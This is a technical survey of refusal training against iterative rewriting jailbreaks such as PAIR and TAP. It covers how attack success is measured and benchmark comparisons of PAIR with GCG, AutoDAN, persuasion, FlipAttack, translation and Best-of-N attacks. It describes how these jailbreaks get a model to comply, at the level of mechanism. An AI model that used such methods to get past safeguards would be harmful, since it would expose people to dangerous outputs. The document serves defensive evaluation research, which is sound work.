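# Sample efficiency of refusal training against iterative prompt-rewriting jailbreaks

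## The attack, the training and how sample efficiency is measured

Companies that build large language models train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or weapon-making. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story, some translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered, and some append a string of odd characters found by computer search. In an *iterative rewriting attack*, a second language model rewords the harmful request and keeps revising it based on the target model's replies until the target complies or the budget runs out.

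The simplest defence is *refusal training*, in which a developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. Whether this is practical depends largely on how many pairs it takes. An attacker model can write new wordings in seconds, so a defence that needs thousands of examples of every new style of attack is slow and expensive to keep current. If thirty examples were enough, a developer could retrain the model every week. But needing few examples doesn't help if the model ends up refusing everything, so *sample efficiency* here means how far attack success falls per training example, for a stated increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Researchers count examples and measure attack success and harmless refusals in several incompatible ways, and the choice of method can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

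### How PAIR works

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the standard iterative rewriting attack. It uses three models. The *attacker* writes prompts, the *target* is the model under attack, and the *judge* decides whether a reply amounts to harmful compliance. For a single harmful request the loop runs as follows:

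1. The attacker receives the request as its objective and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies to that prompt.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else.
4. On a 1, the search stops and returns the prompt. On a 0, the prompt, the reply and the score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

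The attacker works from the full history of the exchange, but the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. The target therefore cannot use earlier wordings of a request to recognise a new one, and a defence that acts on single prompts has to stop each rewrite separately. The attacker also writes a short assessment of how each new prompt improves on the last. When Chao and colleagues removed the instruction to do this, the success rate against one target fell from 93% to 87%.

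PAIR needs only the target's text responses, while GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the target's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would change the output. GCG uses them to guide its search for a string of tokens to add to a request. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. GCG also uses around 256,000 queries per request in its usual configuration.

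One run of the loop is a *stream*, and its maximum number of rounds is its *depth*. PAIR runs many streams in parallel, each a separate conversation about the same request. With N streams of depth K, the target answers at most N × K prompts, which is 90 at the default settings of N = 30 and K = 3. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most of their jailbreaks came at the first or second query of a stream, and further rounds found fewer and fewer. Past a depth of about 50, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. With the default settings, PAIR jailbroke between 0 and 88 of 100 test requests, depending on the target. Against Vicuna, a weakly defended open model, a success took about half a minute and cost under three cents.

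Other researchers run the same algorithm with fewer replies per request but still call it PAIR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave it three streams of up to three rounds each, or at most nine replies per request, a tenth of the original allowance. A PAIR success rate therefore means little without the number of replies the attacker was allowed.

### How refusal training works

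A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning nudges the model so that a chosen reply becomes more probable. For a prompt x and a desired reply y of T tokens, training lowers the loss

L(x, y) = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is the average surprise of the model at each token of the desired reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, a study of defences that learn from very little data, use exactly this loss. Suppose x is a harmful prompt and y a refusal. If the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Once training has raised those probabilities to 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and there is little left to learn from that pair.

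The formula has no term for harm, so the loss falls whenever the refusal becomes more likely after this prompt, whatever the reason. A model can lower the loss by recognising the harmful purpose behind a rewrite, or by reacting to the fictional framing, the unusual length, or a phrase the attacker model often uses. It can also make refusals more likely after every prompt, which is the easiest solution when every prompt in the training set is harmful.

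To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, a developer adds harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, so that refusing them raises the loss. Obidov and colleagues take the desired replies from the model as it was before refusal training. They use its refusals for the harmful prompts and its helpful answers for the harmless ones, so the training should change little except when the model refuses.

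The need for harmless examples depends on the kind of training. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a defender in two stages and used harmless prompts only in the second. The first stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several replies to a prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. The model already answered harmless prompts well, so its replies to them scored about the same and gave it nothing to learn from. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which every refusal example pushes the model towards refusing, whether or not it needs the push. The researchers included harmless prompts to offset this.

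### Attack success rate and the judge

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains at least one reply that the judge labels harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attacks. If PAIR fails 89 times on a request and succeeds on the 90th attempt, the request counts as a success. They found an earlier comparison in which one attack reached 89% and GCG 31% on the same Llama 2 model, but the first attack had drawn 392 replies per request and kept the best, while GCG had drawn one. Some papers instead report the *attack rejection rate*, which is close to 100% minus ASR, although a rambling reply that neither refuses nor helps may count as a failed attack under one measure and a successful one under the other.

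The measured success rate depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues tested six candidates on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' most often, at 88%. But they chose Llama Guard, an open classifier with 76% agreement, because it flagged only 7% of harmless replies as jailbreaks and because anyone can rerun it. It also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so success rates measured with it tend to be low.

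Other judges err in the opposite direction. The crudest searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues scored their PAIR attacks on three small open models in three ways. Across 150 combinations of request and model, phrase matching gave an ASR of 91%, a fine-tuned classifier gave 46%, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave 21%, so a defender could report a 70-point drop in ASR by changing only the judge.

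That scoring guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their complaint was that many reported jailbreaks produce replies that do not refuse but are no use to anybody. The StrongREJECT judge answers three questions about a reply: whether it refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

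(1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8.

The score is the sum of the two ratings minus 2, divided by 8, which gives their average on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliant reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains, and so does a compliant reply with the lowest rating on both.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a 0-to-1 scale, phrase matching exceeded the human ratings by an average of 0.48, and StrongREJECT exceeded them by 0.01. They also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, which explains a good part of the gap. Later work broadly supports the design. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found StrongREJECT among the steadier judges on two collections of replies, though all the judges did much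 worse once the researchers removed the plain refusals, leaving only the doubtful cases.

Two models can have the same StrongREJECT average but different ASRs. A model that gives a perfect harmful answer (score 1) to half of all requests and refuses the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that gives a mediocre answer (score 0.5) to every request. Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as a success when it scores above 0.5, so the first model would have an ASR of 50% and the second an ASR of 0%. Markasserithodi and colleagues report averages as their main result, and readers can't convert those into an ASR without the individual scores.

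Judge errors also distort the measured effect of training. If the true success rate is α, and the judge catches a share TPR of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags a share FPR of the other replies, the measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In the PAIR experiments, Llama Guard had a TPR of 53% and an FPR of 7%. With those rates, if training cut the true success rate from 40% to 2%, the measured rate would fall from 25% to 8%. The twentyfold reduction would look threefold because most of the remaining measured successes would be false positives. This calculation also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. Refusal training changes the style of replies, so the error rates may differ, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each target.

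### The cost in harmless use

Three measurements cover most of the usefulness a model can lose through refusal training. The *benign pass rate* is the share of ordinary harmless prompts that the model still answers. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The third is a general test of ability, often MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. Obidov and colleagues report all three, with 500 prompts for the pass rate and 250 for over-refusal.

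A model can have a perfect pass rate and still over-refuse severely. The defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained refused none of 100 ordinary prompts held back from the same source as its harmless training examples. But it answered only 44.4% of 250 XSTest prompts, which are safe but resemble unsafe ones, and only 8% of safe questions set in games or fiction. The attacker model had relied heavily on fictional framings during training, and the defender had evidently learned to refuse the framing itself. Over-refusal is therefore the more informative rate for rewriting attacks, which make harmful requests look like harmless ones.

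### Stored prompts and live attackers

A *static* test uses stored jailbreak prompts that were not written against the trained model. An *adaptive* test runs the attack on the trained model itself. The difference is fundamental for PAIR, because the method works by rewriting prompts in response to the target's replies. A stored PAIR prompt is one that got past some other model, and it isn't rewritten when the trained model refuses it.

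The original PAIR experiments include a static test. Chao and colleagues collected jailbreaks against an undefended model, then sent them to the same model behind SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt and pools the replies. On Vicuna, the success rate dropped from 88% to 39%. The attacker couldn't revise prompts after SmoothLLM blocked them, so 39% is better read as a lower limit on PAIR's success rate against the defended model.

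*CHASE* shows how much results can differ between stored and live attacks. On stored PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, Markasserithodi and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% for their trained defender. When they ran PAIR live against the same defender, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.45 on one set of requests and 0.57 on another. An ASR is a rate, so it can't be compared directly with these averages. But an average of 0.57 means that more than half of the requests in that set drew a harmful reply that scored above zero.

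In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also define "adaptive" more strictly than usual. The attacker must redesign the attack around the defence and put substantial resources into it, so running an off-the-shelf method at its default settings does not qualify. Obidov and colleagues use the looser sense when they test their defence against PAIR, which refines its prompts using the defended model's replies but otherwise follows its standard procedure. This is a stronger test than a static one, but weaker than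 an attack by a determined adversary.

### Repeated tries and small test sets

Suppose an attacker makes k independent tries at one request and each succeeds with probability p. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Now suppose refusal training cuts p from 5% to 0.5%.

| Tries per request | Success before training (p = 5%) | Success after training (p = 0.5%) |
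|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 90 | 99% | 36% |

The training is the same in each row, but the gain appears to be tenfold when the attack gets one try and less than threefold when it gets PAIR's full allowance of 90. The judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of replies would count about 39% of requests as successful attacks after 50 independent tries per request, even if the attack never succeeded.

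Part of any attack's success therefore comes from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. A rewriting attack should be credited only with what it achieves beyond repetition. Each repeat also has to be a new attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a case in which the many stored replies to a request were copies of one attempt, and recommends counting the distinct replies as a routine check.

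The formula applies to a single request, and p varies between requests. If half of them have a p of 10% and the other half a p of zero, the average p is 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 44% of requests, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. The chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially on each request, but the average over requests improves much more slowly, because a small group of very resistant requests makes up more and more of the remaining failures. They fit the average with a power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the curve and adds that the paper's model covers only independent tries, not iterative attacks such as PAIR.

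These models do not fit PAIR because its attacker uses feedback. The attacker's third prompt depends on how the target answered the first two, so p changes from round to round. It may rise as the attacker gets closer to a framing that works, or fall if the attacker keeps trying variations of one that does not. The probability that every round fails is the product of each round's chance of failure given the earlier rounds, and there is no simple way to estimate those chances from a single-try test.

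Separate streams do not share a history, so if each succeeds with probability q, a fair first approximation for the success rate of N streams on one request is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Nguyen and colleagues' results for an iterative attack related to PAIR allow a rough check. One stream of up to five rounds succeeded on 16% of requests to Vicuna. If every request were equally hard, five such streams should succeed on about 58%, and the measured figure was 64%. With only 50 requests and one run of each version, this agreement is weak evidence that much of these attacks' success comes from starting over many times. The early successes that Chao and colleagues saw also suggest this, but less clearly than they seem to, because easy requests tend to succeed first, leaving harder ones for later rounds however useful the feedback is.

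A test can also be too small to show that training has stopped an attack completely. If the attack's true success rate is 3% per prompt, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 test prompts is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Zero successes in 100 prompts is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts, or roughly 6% for 50 prompts and 1.3% for 235. The same limit applies to false refusals, so a model that refuses none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a false refusal rate of about 3%.

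Together, the two calculations show that a model can pass a static test and still be vulnerable to repeated tries. Suppose a test finds no successful attacks in 100 single tries, but the true success rate is 3%. If every request has the same 3% chance, an attacker with 20 independent tries per request succeeds on 46% of requests. If 3% of requests always work and the rest never do, 20 tries still succeed on only 3%. A single-try test cannot distinguish these cases. The limit also covers only prompts like those in the test, and a live attacker's next rewrite may not be one of them.

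### Sample efficiency as a curve

Let A(n) be the ASR after training on n examples. Sample-efficient training makes A(n) fall steeply as n grows, but a steep fall alone is not enough to show sample efficiency, since a handful of examples and a high learning rate can produce a model that refuses everything, with an ASR of zero.

The comparison therefore needs a fixed over-refusal rate. Suppose method A reaches an ASR of 5% with 30 examples but refuses 60% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, while method B needs 120 examples to reach 5% and refuses 8% of such prompts throughout. On ASR alone, method A is four times as efficient. But if the developer can tolerate at most 10% over-refusal, method A has no usable result at any ASR, and only method B has results to plot. In practice, an experimenter would adjust the share of harmless examples or the length of training, for example, until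 every model refuses harmless prompts equally often, then plot ASR against n.

Published results seldom come in that form. Obidov and colleagues report ASR and over-refusal together at 30 and 120 examples, which shows the trade-off, but their method's average over-refusal rises from 10% to 13% between the two, so part of the gain in robustness may come from refusing more in general. The five models in that study also differed before any training, when they rejected between 43% and 87% of the attack prompts. An ASR that starts at 13% cannot fall by 50 points, so measuring the reduction in points per example favors methods tested on models that start out weaker.

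### What counts as one example

The remaining difficulty is how to count n. In an invented example, a team chooses 10 harmful requests and runs a rewriting attack until it has five successful rewrites of each. A program then turns every rewrite into 20 variants by swapping words and reordering sentences. For each variant, the team samples eight replies from the model, keeps the best refusal as the desired answer, and adds one harmless example. After training, the ASR has fallen 40 points, from 60% to 20%.

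| What n counts | n | Fall in ASR per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 4 points |
| Successful rewrites | 50 | 0.8 points |
| Machine-made variants | 1,000 | 0.04 points |
| Variants plus harmless examples | 2,000 | 0.02 points |
| Sampled replies | 8,000 | 0.005 points |

A paper could honestly report any of five sample counts for this one experiment, the largest 800 times the smallest. The right count depends on what is scarce. A company that has just discovered a new attack in its logs wants to know how many observed rewrites it needs before it can act, and variants generated from those rewrites don't add to that number. Some defences rely on this and build their whole training set from a single observed jailbreak. A team short of computing time cares about the number of training pairs or sampled replies. Someone who asks whether the training carries over to new kinds of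 harm should count requests, because 1,000 prompts about 10 requests still cover only 10 harmful purposes. Variants of one rewrite also resemble each other closely, so 1,000 of them will normally teach a model less than 1,000 separate rewrites would.

The table omits the number of queries needed to obtain the rewrites. Chao and colleagues found that a successful PAIR attack took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 56 against Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on only 4% of requests. The better a model already resists the attack, the more queries a developer needs to find each new example of failure.

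Real studies differ in these ways. For the main training of the *CHASE* defender, Markasserithodi and colleagues used about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites, then sampled several replies to each rewrite to find good refusals. Depending on what is counted, n could be 800, 1,600 or much higher. The share of harmless examples is also unclear, because they describe the fine-tuning set as three equal parts, two of them harmful, but also report a one-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless examples.

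Obidov and colleagues use n = 30 to mean 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. In their main experiment, the harmful prompts are five plain requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five GCG prompts. The experiment uses PAIR only for testing, so none of its training examples are iterative rewrites.

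## How iterative rewriting compares with other jailbreaks on benchmarks

PAIR's published success rates vary widely, even on the same model. Four research teams used PAIR to attack the open model Llama-2-7B with no added defence, and measured success rates of 4%, 8%, 11% and 34%. They also disagreed about whether PAIR or GCG was the stronger attack. Unless stated otherwise, all the results below are for *undefended* models, meaning models with only the safety training they had when their developers released them.

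### The other attacks

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is the method most similar to PAIR. Its attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, forming a tree, and an evaluator model prunes some branches before their prompts reach the target. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes this pruning as removing prompts that are no longer requests for the original content.

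AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from human-written jailbreaks, recombines and rewords them, and keeps the versions that make a harmful reply most likely. Like GCG, it needs access to the model's internals. In persuasion prompts (PAP), an attacker model rewords the request using a list of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, without seeing the target's replies. Human-written jailbreaks are fixed templates shared online. FlipAttack reverses the order of words or letters in a request and asks the target to restore it. Translation attacks translate the request into a language with little safety training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translate the reply back.

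*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024) sorts 17 attacks by how each one produces its prompts. It groups PAIR, TAP and GCG together because all three revise a prompt using feedback, either a judge's score or a gradient, and none needs an existing jailbreak to start from. It puts AutoDAN in a different group because AutoDAN starts its search from human-written jailbreaks. AutoDAN is therefore at a disadvantage from the start against a model already trained to resist those jailbreaks.

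### The first comparisons

In their original experiments, Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG and with ten popular human-written templates on 100 requests. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests on Vicuna and 4% on Llama 2, compared with 56% and 2% for GCG. The templates averaged 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4, while PAIR reached 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. The comparison favored the templates, because Chao and colleagues had picked the ten most successful ones.

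PAIR's prompts also worked better than GCG's on most other models. Prompts that had succeeded against Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time and on Gemini 25% of the time, while GCG's suffixes for Vicuna worked 4% of the time on each. On GPT-3.5, GCG did slightly better, at 57% to PAIR's 52%. A filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but cut PAIR's only from 88% to 81%, because its prompts are ordinary sentences. These results gave PAIR its reputation as an attack that takes few resources and is hard to filter out.

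The target models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the test materials from this period remain more useful. JailbreakBench supplied a fixed set of 100 requests in ten categories, StrongREJECT supplied its scoring guide, and HarmBench, another public benchmark released in 2024, supplied requests, standard implementations of the attacks and a trained judge. Researchers still use AdvBench, an older collection with many near-duplicates. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in it, so a model that is unusually good or bad at refusing those requests will get a misleading score on the whole set.

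*JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al., 2025), the broadest of the early comparisons, tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions. The most successful attack, which improves a human-written template by random search, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 85%. The best attack reached 88% on Llama 3 but only 55% on the newer Llama 3.1.

However, Llama 2, the most resistant model in the study, gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly. The questions cover 16 kinds of content that companies' usage policies forbid. If Llama 3.1 did no better than Llama 2, direct questions alone would account for more than half of the 55%. In a later study, Llama 2 complied with 1% of direct requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. An ASR of 50% therefore indicates a much stronger attack on those requests than on the earlier study's questions.

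### TAP against PAIR

Sabbaghi and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 HarmBench requests and 11 targets. TAP had the higher success rate on nine targets, tied with PAIR on one, and succeeded on one fewer request than PAIR on the other.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% |
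| o1-preview | 16% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 92% | 90% |

With 50 requests, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the gaps on Gemini and o1-preview are only two requests each. The direction is consistent enough to suggest that TAP is usually the stronger attack, though it makes extra calls to its evaluator. The table omits four targets, all of them models with added defences. Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked three of these with GCG, whose success rate was at most 6%, compared with 22% to 98% for PAIR.

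None of these targets is a current model. Some of the 2026 comparisons use newer models, but these are small open ones, as GCG and AutoDAN require. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about how PAIR would rank among jailbreaks on the strongest current systems.

### Three comparisons from 2026

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran six attacks on six models as the baseline for a new defence. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, scored the responses with HarmBench's judge, and kept HarmBench's default settings for every attack except FlipAttack. The attacks took about 80% of the project's 5,200 GPU hours, and GCG was so slow that they cut its test to 100 requests on one model and 50 on another.

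Obidov and colleagues tested each attack with 235 prompts on five models and used an open classifier, WildGuard, to decide whether the model had refused. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 requests from each of two public collections, JailbreakBench and BeaverTails. They reported average StrongREJECT scores.

The table gives the undefended results from all three. For Obidov and colleagues, it shows the share of attempts that the model did not reject.

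| Study and measure | Target | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AutoDAN | PAP | Human-written | FlipAttack | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong, ASR (%) | Llama-2-7B | 11.0 | – | 58.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10.0 | – |
| | Llama-3-8B | 18.5 | – | 17.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 23.0 | – |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 31.0 | – | 59.5 | 89.5 | 5.2 | 39.0 | 21.0 | – |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 | – | 40.0 | 81.0 | 2.9 | 47.1 | 82.0 | – |
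| | Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0 | – | 46.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 61.0 | – |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 40.0 | – | 70.0 | 71.5 | 3.8 | 17.3 | 73.5 | – |
| Obidov and colleagues, not rejected (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | – | 9.4 | – | – | 28.1 | – | – |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 62.1 | – | 41.7 | – | – | 56.2 | – | – |
| | OpenChat-3.5-7B | 69.8 | – | 64.7 | – | – | 51.1 | – | – |
| | Vicuna-13B | 52.8 | – | 28.1 | – | – | 47.2 | – | – |
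| | Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | – | 8.5 | – | – | 31.5 | – | – |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues, StrongREJECT (0 to 1) | Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.575 | – | 0.618 | 0.472 | – | – | 0.091 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.501 | – | 0.509 | 0.646 | – | – | 0.040 |

The ranking of PAIR and GCG depends on the target model. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama-2-7B, GCG had a success rate of 58% and PAIR 11%, a gap far larger than chance could explain. On Llama-3-8B, the two differed by only two requests out of 200, and GCG led on the other four models. PAIR was clearly more successful in the AttentionSwitch study by Obidov and colleagues, where five models rejected an average of 49% of PAIR attempts and 70% of GCG attempts. PAIR's lead was 34 points on Gemma-3-27B but only 5 points on OpenChat-3.5, which is within the margin of error. OpenChat also failed to reject 31% of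 plain harmful requests, which left less room for either attack to raise the success rate.

GCG's strength depends on the version. Obidov and colleagues also ran a variant that looks for one suffix to use on many requests. It beat ordinary GCG on all five models, averaging 38% against 30%, and narrowly beat PAIR on OpenChat.

In the *CHASE* experiments, PAIR scores highest on both sets of requests. On BeaverTails, it leads AutoDAN by only 0.011, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods on 100 requests. On JailbreakBench, it leads the runner-up, PAP, by 0.059. The study has no GCG results on this measure, so it can't settle the disagreement between the other two studies.

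PAIR was neither the best nor the worst attack on any of Coalson and Hong's six models. Its success rates ranged from 11% to 40%, while AutoDAN's ranged from 0% to almost 90%. AutoDAN failed on the two Llama models, where the human-written templates also worked only 1% and 3% of the time. On the two Gemma models, the templates worked 39% and 47% of the time and AutoDAN succeeded on at least 81% of requests. This pattern is consistent with AutoDAN starting from human-written material, but that can't fully explain it, because AutoDAN did well on Llama-3.1-8B in the *CHASE* experiments. PAIR's steadier results make it a reasonable standard test, but a developer who tests only with PAIR could miss a much larger weakness to another attack.

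### Averages over many prompts

In the PAP column for Coalson and Hong, persuasion prompts succeeded on 2% to 8% of tries, yet they were among the strongest attacks on Llama-3.1-8B in the *CHASE* experiments. A difference in counting probably explains the gap.

Coalson and Hong report a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, and the interval's width indicates roughly how many replies were used. The interval for PAIR on Gemma-2-9B runs from 25.9% to 38.8%, which is consistent with 200 replies, or one per request. The intervals for PAP are much narrower and imply around 8,000 replies, or 40 per request. Those for human-written templates imply around 2,000, or 10 per request. So the PAP figure appears to be the success rate of an average persuasion prompt, while the PAIR figure is the success rate of the one prompt that a search selected.

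The difference can be very large. If each persuasion prompt had an independent 4% chance on every request, at least one of 40 would succeed on 80% of requests. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests resist every technique. Nguyen and colleagues scored PAP on the best of five replies to each request, and it came first of eight attacks under their StrongREJECT-style judge, with 53% across three models. The same correction also makes the human-written templates look more dangerous. Even without it, an average template beat PAIR by 47% to 32% on Gemma-2-9B, using no search and no attacker model.

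### One model, four results

Llama-2-7B appears in four of these studies, which makes it the best available case for seeing how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Requests | Judge | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 100, JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 4% | 2% |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 50, HarmBench | HarmBench classifier and manual check | 34% | 32% |
| Coalson and Hong | 200, HarmBench and AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 11% | 58% |
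| Nguyen and colleagues | 50, AdvBench | Language model with StrongREJECT guide | 8% | 18% |

GCG's rate varies even more than PAIR's, from 2% to 58%. GCG has no attacker model, so differences between attacker models can't fully explain the variation. Neither can judge errors, since correcting for the jailbreaks that Llama Guard misses would raise PAIR's 4% to at most about 8%. Chao and colleagues ran each model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Llama 2's default includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, which probably lowered both rates.

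The four studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran their three-judge comparison on eight attacks in all, and PAIR's place in the ranking changed with the judge.

| Judge | PAIR | GCG | PAIR's rank among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 91% | 66% | 2nd |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 46% | 21% | 2nd |
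| StrongREJECT guide | 21% | 27% | 6th |

PAIR beats GCG by 25 points with the first two judges but loses by 6 points with the third. The difference between judges is larger on Llama 2 alone, where PAIR scores 88% and GCG 34% under phrase matching, but PAIR scores 8% and GCG 18% under the StrongREJECT guide. PAIR is evidently better at avoiding refusals than at getting useful harmful content, at least with the small budget in this study.

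The same problem is most extreme for translation, which ranked first under phrase matching, with 96%, and last under the StrongREJECT guide, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help in doing harm. Chu and colleagues had anticipated this and gave their judge a separate check that fails any reply that only rephrases or translates the question. Similarly, in *CHASE*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 46% of the translated BeaverTails requests without refusing, but the average score was only 0.091.

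Judges might also explain part of the disagreement between the 2026 studies. PAIR wins when Obidov and colleagues check whether the model rejected the prompt, a test that would favour an attack that avoids refusals, while GCG wins when Coalson and Hong check whether the reply is harmful. Obidov and colleagues did compare WildGuard with a human annotator and found 96% agreement on harmful prompts, but they covered only 180 replies to those prompts across nine attacks, so few can have come from PAIR. The judge matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine the order alone, because Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same classifier as Coalson and Hong, removed false positives by hand, and still found PAIR slightly ahead of GCG on Llama-2-7B and 22 points ahead on Llama-3-8B.

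### The number of tries

In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 25 replies per request for Rewriting, the relative of PAIR discussed earlier, in which the target model itself rephrases the request. They allowed one reply for DeepInception, a fixed template that wraps the request in layers of fiction. On Vicuna, Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When they limited both attacks to five replies, which meant cutting Rewriting from five streams to one, the ranking reversed and DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. Because they changed the number of replies and the number of streams together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

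With a large enough budget, even a crude attack can score highly. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random changes to a prompt, such as shuffling letters and switching capitals, and keeps sampling until something works, without learning from the target's replies. On Llama-2-7B, Coalson and Hong measured a success rate of 91% for Best-of-N after 1,200 tries per request and 98% after 7,200, compared with 11% for PAIR. On Gemma-2-2B, Best-of-N reached 74% and 82%, compared with 31% for PAIR. Some of the Best-of-N successes may be judge errors that accumulated over many tries.

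A company can notice thousands of garbled versions of one request much more easily than a few dozen fluent ones, so a higher success rate does not make Best-of-N a better attack in practice. PAIR's advantage is the small number of queries it needs, which a table of success rates does not show. Queries are also hard to count fairly. Chu and colleagues point out that a "step" of GCG is a round of optimisation, while a step of TAP is a query to the target, and that TAP's count leaves out the calls to its evaluator.

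### The strength of the attacker model

PAIR's effectiveness depends on the strength of the model that writes its prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B with each method, using first Vicuna-13B and then Mixtral, a stronger open model, as the attacker.

| Method | Vicuna-13B as attacker | Mixtral as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP | 18% | 76% |

GCG reached 44% on the same target, which was more than twice PAIR's success rate with Vicuna as the attacker but only two-thirds of its rate with Mixtral. The choice of attacker therefore determined which method appeared more effective. TAP's advantage over PAIR also disappeared with the weaker attacker, which suggests that a more elaborate search adds little when the attacker model produces few good prompts.

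The choice of attacker model mattered less against an easier target. When Chao and colleagues attacked Vicuna, changing the attacker from Vicuna to Mixtral raised PAIR's success rate from 78% to 88% and cut the queries per success from 20 to 10. GPT-3.5 did worst as an attacker, with 69%, although it was larger than the other two. Chao and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it less effective, and that it was harder to keep to the output format PAIR needs.

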